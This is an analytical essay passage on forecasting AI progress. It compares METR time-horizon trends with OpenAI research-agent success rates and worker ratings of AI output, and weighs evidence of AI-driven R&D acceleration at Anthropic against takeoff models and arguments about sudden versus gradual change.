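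The two possibilities lead to different forecasts. Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon on tests and a 1.6-hour horizon on real work, and the test horizon doubles every four months. If the test horizon stays ten times as long as the real-work horizon, the real-work horizon will reach 40 hours in 19 months. If the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months, reaching 40 hours will take 37 months, and after two years the test horizon will be 80 times as long as the real-work horizon.

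The choice of test tasks gives some reason to expect slower growth on real work. METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Another reason is that AI developers focus on training models on checkable work.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

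The models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR described the work of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use.

Neither result provides a growth rate. The distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no unit, so the change can't be compared with the 3.6-month doubling time METR found for the horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify. Expert scoring is slow, and experts may disagree about what counts as good.

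In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some OpenAI researchers report a similar shortage of judgment, describing agents as lacking "research taste" and producing low-quality work that needs close review. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

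### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed record of how agents perform on real assignments is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post that covers the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. Another AI agent judged whether each session had succeeded and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

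The figures exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. If those made up a quarter of all sessions, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 60%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published in November, used a revised method and reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's curve to these four percentages gives a rough estimate of the implied horizons. The calculation treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, one doubling apart.

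| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely grows. They differ because success rose more on the longer tasks in log-odds, which made the curve flatter. If the slope had stayed at 0.6 throughout, the same gains would have doubled the horizon about every 3.6 months at every level of reliability. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, with a doubling time of about eight months, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

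The real growth could be slower than any of these figures, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in the mix of tasks. This could be a large effect, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. The rates for answering questions and building environments come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others from OpenAI's post:

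| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Suppose that agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If researchers delegated only inference tasks at first and later made monitoring 39% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Some effect of this kind is plausible because, according to OpenAI's September post, agents had mostly written code for research and infrastructure in January, and by August their use had grown notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work where they succeed most often.

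But changes in the mix can also hide some of the progress. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder assignments of the same length, which lowers the success rate. The September post describes researchers delegating higher-level work more often. OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

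AI's success rates also vary widely within a single workplace. If the tasks are about equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% is about four doublings of the horizon on METR's scale, or a factor of 16. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories of work between August and October, from 69% for communication and 58% for analysis to 43% for building research infrastructure. This range is narrower because each category averages over many kinds of task. There could be just as much variation within software, for which METR gives a single figure.

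An agent that fails half the time can still be valuable if checking its work is much quicker than doing the work. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said how much they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

### Naam's comparison with the charts

Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts based on METR's horizons badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Predictions from the ECI, using the rule that five points equal one doubling, are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates.

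Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data imply, to allow for failures that are weak evidence about an agent's ability. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible assignment, and sometimes its tools break down. The right size of the adjustment is uncertain, but Naam found that other reasonable choices did not change his overall conclusions.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time each side uses to measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own researchers would take, a tenfold correction shrinks the gaps to factors of about three and four. That is two doublings or less, or six to seven months of progress at METR's recent rate, compared with about a year and a half without the correction.

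The predicted horizons are uncertain too. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, the longest that Naam gives from METR's own tests, was four hours. This is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, less than half the 33-fold gap he reports. Newer models probably have longer horizons, but the 33-fold gap depends on the old relation between index points and doublings holding for models that METR had not tested in this way.

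Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than it would have under either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. The flattening in OpenAI's March and October figures fits this claim, but the same figures imply fast growth at 50% success, which narrows it. Agents may be quickly gaining the ability to complete long tasks some of the time, while becoming reliable at short ones only slowly. That would delay their use for work that nobody checks more than for work that a researcher reviews anyway.

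Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth. OpenAI's data cover a few months, during which the mix of tasks changed, so they can't yet establish a separate, slower trend for real work. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, which matters much less if performance on real work improves at the same rate as performance on the tests.

### Workers' ratings of AI output

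The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which experienced workers rated AI output. The researchers started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept tasks for which a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. From 6,648 of these tasks they created about 12,000 specific assignments. Five of the study's 41 models attempted each assignment.

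Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each assignment would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without editing. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Longer assignments were only slightly harder for the models. Each tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the fall was 1.08, four times as steep. That estimate pools all of METR's models. METR's own curves for individual agents are steeper still, since a slope of 0.6 per doubling equals about 2 per tenfold increase. The table gives the predicted success rates if every curve passes through 60% at an hour and a half:

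| Task length for a person | Workers' ratings (0.27) | METR's data, pooled (1.08) | Single METR agent (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 82% | 92% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 34% | 17% |

A steep curve produces what Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave". As models improve, they go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time, while much longer tasks remain out of reach. With a flat curve, the same improvement raises success rates by a similar amount on tasks of all lengths, like a "rising tide". In the study, newer models did better than older ones by almost the same amount at every length.

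The flat curve also makes the study's doubling time misleading. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tests. But doubling the length of these tasks hardly makes them harder, so models need to improve only a little to achieve each doubling. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rate. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

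The doubling time and slope in the MIT data imply that the log-odds of success rise by about 0.36 a year. A single METR agent's slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months imply a rise of 1.8 a year. At those rates, a typical task would take nearly eight years to go from 20% to 80% success in the MIT data, but only about a year and a half on METR's tests. If the workers' ratings are a better guide to office work, its automation will be much more gradual than the software chart suggests. It could still be extensive, since Mertens and colleagues project that models will give usable answers to 88 to 97% of such assignments by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace.

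Differences between occupations were modest. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the text-based part of the job. At 0.36 log-odds a year, models would take a little over two years to improve by that much. In half of the 22 occupation groups, success showed no statistically significant decline as tasks got longer.

The flat curve may partly reflect how the study set and graded the tasks. Each task came with all the information the model needed, whereas finding that information is a large part of many jobs. The models couldn't open files or ask anyone a question, and had to answer in at most 700 words. An answer that short can hardly contain the full product of 20 hours of programming, the average length reported for computing and mathematical tasks. If raters accepted a good outline instead, long tasks would look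 easier than they are. Mertens and colleagues expect the word limit to make answers to long tasks worse, which would make those tasks look harder than they are.

They also tested whether errors in the workers' time estimates could have flattened the curve. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, which they consider implausible. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed little. They think the results most likely differ because METR's software and research problems have more definite answers than most office work.

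The results for computing occupations don't fit that explanation well. Their curve in the MIT study had a slope of 0.29, almost as flat as the overall curve. At OpenAI, where agents had to do real research work, success fell by 10 or 11 percentage points when task length doubled, compared with about two points on the MIT curve. The difference may therefore depend less on the field than on whether the model has to write a plausible answer or produce something that works. To test this, researchers could give agents the files and tools for a sample of the MIT assignments, let them do the whole job, and ask the same workers to rate the finished product.

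## Whether a smooth past rules out a sudden future

Even if task length has grown smoothly so far, the trend could change as AI becomes more capable. AI may speed up the research that improves it, and there is some evidence from inside Anthropic that this is already happening. Task length may also start to grow faster than exponentially, or steady gains may carry AI past a threshold at which it can suddenly do whole jobs.

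### Faster research at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, 2026. The work ran for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, which METR didn't test itself.

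The published assessment centres on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

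The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists among the important limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

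After weighing all the evidence, including much that they couldn't publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### A jump or a change of rate

If progress over one year averages twice its old pace, the cause could be a single jump or a lasting increase in pace. The table compares two invented histories that both begin in October 2025 and reach the same point a year later. It measures progress by the number of months it would have taken at the old pace.

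| Months since October 2025 | One jump after six months, otherwise the old pace | Constant pace of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| 18 | 28.8 | 34.2 |

If progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, the average pace since October 2025 would keep falling, from 2.2 times the old pace at nine months to 1.9 times at twelve and 1.6 times at eighteen. If the pace itself had changed for good, the average would stay at 1.9 times the old pace.

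Outsiders who saw only Claude Mythos Preview in the spring had some reason to suspect a jump. Starting from a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated by extrapolation that Mythos Preview's was 87 hours. That would be almost three doublings in about two months.

The later models fit a lasting change better than a one-time jump. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Adding unreleased models to the data raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 Anthropic had given with its Haiku 5.5 model. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos Preview, newer models should have lowered the estimate. Brinsa also reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. However, the record is only a year long and covers one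 company, and a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the change look larger than it was.

### What caused the acceleration

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

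Higher spending on computers and researchers could instead explain the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of spending. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that there was no consensus on the cause.

Whether the pace keeps rising depends on what doubled it. If hiring did, the company would have to hire still faster or better people to raise it again, whereas if AI did, the next model could raise it further without any extra spending. *METR Time Horizons*, which attributed the faster growth since 2024 to spending on reinforcement learning, predicted that this growth would slow because a budget can't keep growing tenfold.

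Outsiders can't decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to Xataka, the redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and how much of the progress came from compute, data and algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

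### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A doubled pace is not in itself an explosion, because Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile holds only if each gain in research speed leads to another at least as quickly, and a single measurement of the speed can't show that. The next table follows two invented cases that both start at twice the old pace. In one, the pace doubles each time researchers make as much progress as two years at the old rate would have brought, which is roughly the amount Anthropic made in the year to October 2026. In the other, each doubling of the pace takes twice as much progress as the one before, because the easier improvements run out.

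| Pace compared with the old rate | Time at this pace, constant progress per doubling | Time at this pace, twice as much progress each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 times | 3 months | 12 months |
| 16 times | 1.5 months | 12 months |

If each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress, the periods between doublings add up to less than 24 months however many there are, so the pace would grow without limit within two years. The pace doubles only once a year, indefinitely, if difficulty rises, which is still very fast but gives people a year to respond to each step.

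METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration will compound. If it does, she writes, a "naive extrapolation" would lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. This is her own opinion, and she did not work on the assessment.

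Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a reason why it might not. In informal polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR put the acceleration of the whole company at about two. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but both numbers could be right if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall pace is then:

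1 / (1 − f + f / 12)

For this to equal two, *f* must be about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the remaining work would limit the overall speedup to 2.2 times. For the work to go much faster, AI would have to take over some of the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs or deciding which experiment to do next.

Lines of code are an equally poor guide to research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. METR was told that AI mostly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Some researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. If AI takes over those parts, the share of work it speeds up will grow, and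 the limit of 2.2 will no longer apply.

### Horizons that grow without limit

Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially because of how METR defines them. If a system could do everything a skilled person can do, over any length of time, its success rate would not fall below that of people at any task length, so it would have no finite time horizon. For AI to reach that level by a given date, its horizon would have to pass through every finite length before then, so the doublings would have to come faster and faster.

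Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should be able to do tasks of several months too. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks may require many new skills, but going from one-month to one-year projects may require few.

The mathematics is simple. If the first doubling takes *D* days and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take:

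D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When *r* is below one, the total approaches D / (1 − r), the time at which the horizon becomes infinite. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling that takes 110 days, the recent rate on software tasks. It uses a working year of 2,048 hours.

| Each doubling takes | One working year | 128 working years | No finite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
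| 10% less | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| The same time | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | never |
| 10% more | 2.9 years | 8.4 years | never |

The curve is continuous in every row. But if each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, AI would go from year-long tasks to tasks of any length in about four months.

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, includes this possibility in its timelines model, which uses the horizon to forecast when an AI will be able to take over the coding work at a leading AI company. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier or harder, much as *r* does here. A value of one gives ordinary exponential growth.

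Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. But he objects that the forecast depends heavily on how much faster, and there is little data on that. Changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050. One of the AI Futures forecasters replied that the range is even wider, because the model also allows growth slower than exponential, which can delay the date indefinitely. With purely exponential growth, his own settings gave 2035. He put little weight on that date because it also depends on how long a horizon an automated coder would need, which people disagree about a great deal.

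The existing record isn't enough to estimate *r* precisely. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, four doublings in a row might take 120, 108, 97 and 87 days. A factor-of-two error in a single horizon is a whole doubling, which is more than enough to hide this pattern. Moss reached much the same conclusion after reanalysing METR's full set of results and finding that four shapes of growth fitted equally well.

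An infinite horizon would not necessarily mean a sudden rise in ability, either. An agent that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 1.6 hours if the slope of its success curve is 0.6, about 17 hours if the slope is 0.1, and more than 600 years of full-time work if the slope is 0.02. An agent whose curve flattened like this would have got better at long tasks, but it would still fail 40% of the one-hour ones. The horizon stops being a sensitive measure and becomes almost meaningless when length adds little difficulty.

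It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to finish a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or entirely alone. METR has no tasks with several rounds of human feedback, so its data can't show which is true.

### When steady gains cross a threshold

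Steady improvement can also have sudden effects when a job needs several skills at once. Suppose a job requires ten skills and goes wrong if any of them fails. If an AI applies each skill correctly 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it does the whole job correctly 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). At 99% per skill, it succeeds 90% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for errors per step in a long task, but skills can improve at different times.

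If a job requires ten skills, the one that improves most slowly determines when AI can do the job reliably. An AI that is 99% reliable at each of nine skills and 30% reliable at the tenth does the job correctly 27% of the time. If the tenth skill rises to 95%, the success rate rises to 87%. An employer who had watched the other nine skills improve for years would have seen little benefit until then. Many jobs may also be waiting on the same skill, such as using a computer screen reliably, so they could all become automatable within a short time even if AI acquires skills one by one.

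Two things weaken this conclusion. Failures are rarely independent, because an easy case is easy for most of the skills at once. If all ten skills failed on the same 10% of cases, the AI would do the whole job correctly 90% of the time. Employers can also reorganise the work. If the tenth skill takes a tenth of the working time, a person who does only that part can handle ten times as many cases, so much of the effect on employment would come before the AI had mastered that skill.

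In Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, published in January 2023 and summarized by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the work still left to humans can hold back progress until AI takes it over. The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It assumes that systems with more effective compute can do a larger share of human work. Davidson estimated that going from 20% of jobs to all of them would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute, with the most weight around 10,000 times.

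Two kinds of feedback then speed up the growth of effective compute. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI also does a growing part of the research on software and chips. In Davidson's example, 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI matches human researchers, the same gain might need 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But a company with enough computing power to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it, which could finish the work within about a month if they could all work in parallel.

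Davidson limits this effect with an equation from economics, in which output depends on work that can be automated and work that can't. In a stripped-down form, with AI doing a share *s* of the tasks, it is:

output = (s × A^ρ + (1 − s) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*A* is the amount of AI work on each automated task, *H* is the amount of human work on each of the others, and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. Davidson used −0.5, which makes the human tasks a serious bottleneck. If *A* grows without limit while *H* stays at one, output can rise only to 1 / (1 − s)²:

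| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible output, with the starting level as 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |

This simple version leaves out the gain from moving people to the tasks that remain, but it shows the pattern. Going from 50% to 80% of tasks raises the limit about sixfold, while going from 90% to 99% raises it a hundredfold. Even if an AI took over tasks at a constant rate, output would grow far faster at the end than at the beginning. The timing of that faster growth depends on the last few tasks, which a trend in average task length describes least well.

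According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expects AI to take three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them, then another one to 12 months to become far better than people at nearly all mental work. These estimates depend heavily on his assumptions. The rapid growth disappears if extra AI researchers add little because their work can't be done in parallel, or if AI is a poor substitute for the remaining human work. The blog's author thinks these effects would prevent rapid growth only at values that don't match what economists have observed, but grants that 100 million AI workers would be an unusual case.

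The model can't show that growth will be smooth, because it assumes that capability depends continuously on effective compute. The people Davidson was answering doubt that assumption. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think somebody might find a new method of building AI that works much better than current ones, which would make estimates based on today's methods irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten describes the last part of Davidson's report as partly an acknowledgment that he had assumed most of these concerns away.

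### What the past record is worth

People who expect gradual change argue that a long record without jumps makes a jump less likely. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose each doubling of the horizon has the same unknown chance of containing a jump, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely at the start. After *n* doublings without a jump, the probability that the next *m* will also have none is:

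(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The horizon doubled about 15 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. If none of those doublings contained a jump, the probability of no jump is 70% over the next seven doublings and 53% over the next 14. The record is evidence for smooth growth, but even on these favourable assumptions it leaves a substantial chance of a jump before AI can do very long tasks.

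Those who expect a sudden change reject the assumption that the chance of one is constant. Yudkowsky expects a break only when AI becomes general enough to drive its own improvement. If smooth progress before that point is as likely on his view as on the gradual view, the record so far favours neither view.

That reply protects the theory from the evidence of smooth trends, but it also means that a jump in chess or programming couldn't have counted much in the theory's favour. The case for a sudden break then has to rest on arguments about how intelligence works and on comparisons with evolution or nuclear physics. These arguments may be right, but people who don't already find them convincing have no earlier successful predictions to go on.

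Supporters of this view could make it testable by naming the level of generality at which they expect the break. For example, they could predict a break within a year of AI becoming able to do the most important parts of model training without people. If AI then did that work for two years and progress stayed steady, the prediction would have failed. If supporters raised the level each time an AI passed it, no one could test the view until the break happened.

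The gradual view can become just as hard to test. In the hypothetical case where the pace of research doubles with each fixed amount of progress, no model departs sharply from the trend just before it. Someone who holds the gradual view could call that outcome gradual, even though the pace would rise from 2 to 16 times the old rate in 21 months. A useful prediction of gradual change has to include a minimum time for the change, as Christiano's four-year doubling of the economy does.

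Even people who use the trend for forecasting don't expect it to last indefinitely. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending it much beyond tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours), because AI will probably speed up AI research by then. It adds that growth in computing power might slow around 2030, which would slow the trend. A month-long horizon is only 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, or about a year at the recent rate.

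Forecasters can easily miss a change of rate, even when past growth has been smooth. The pace recently doubled, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much warning a smooth curve gives

Steady growth gives people time to prepare, as defenders of gradual arrival also argue, but only if they can see it happening. If a company uses a model internally for four months before anyone outside hears of it, outsiders miss four months of progress at the old pace. If progress is twice as fast, they miss what would have taken eight months at the old pace, and if it is eight times as fast, 32 months. Growth that is smooth inside the company would then look like a series of jumps from outside.

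Anthropic's own threshold shows that this delay can matter. Cotra explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that is plausibly due to AI automating research. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that the company had already crossed it.

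Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that judgment on November 5, almost four months after the July date.
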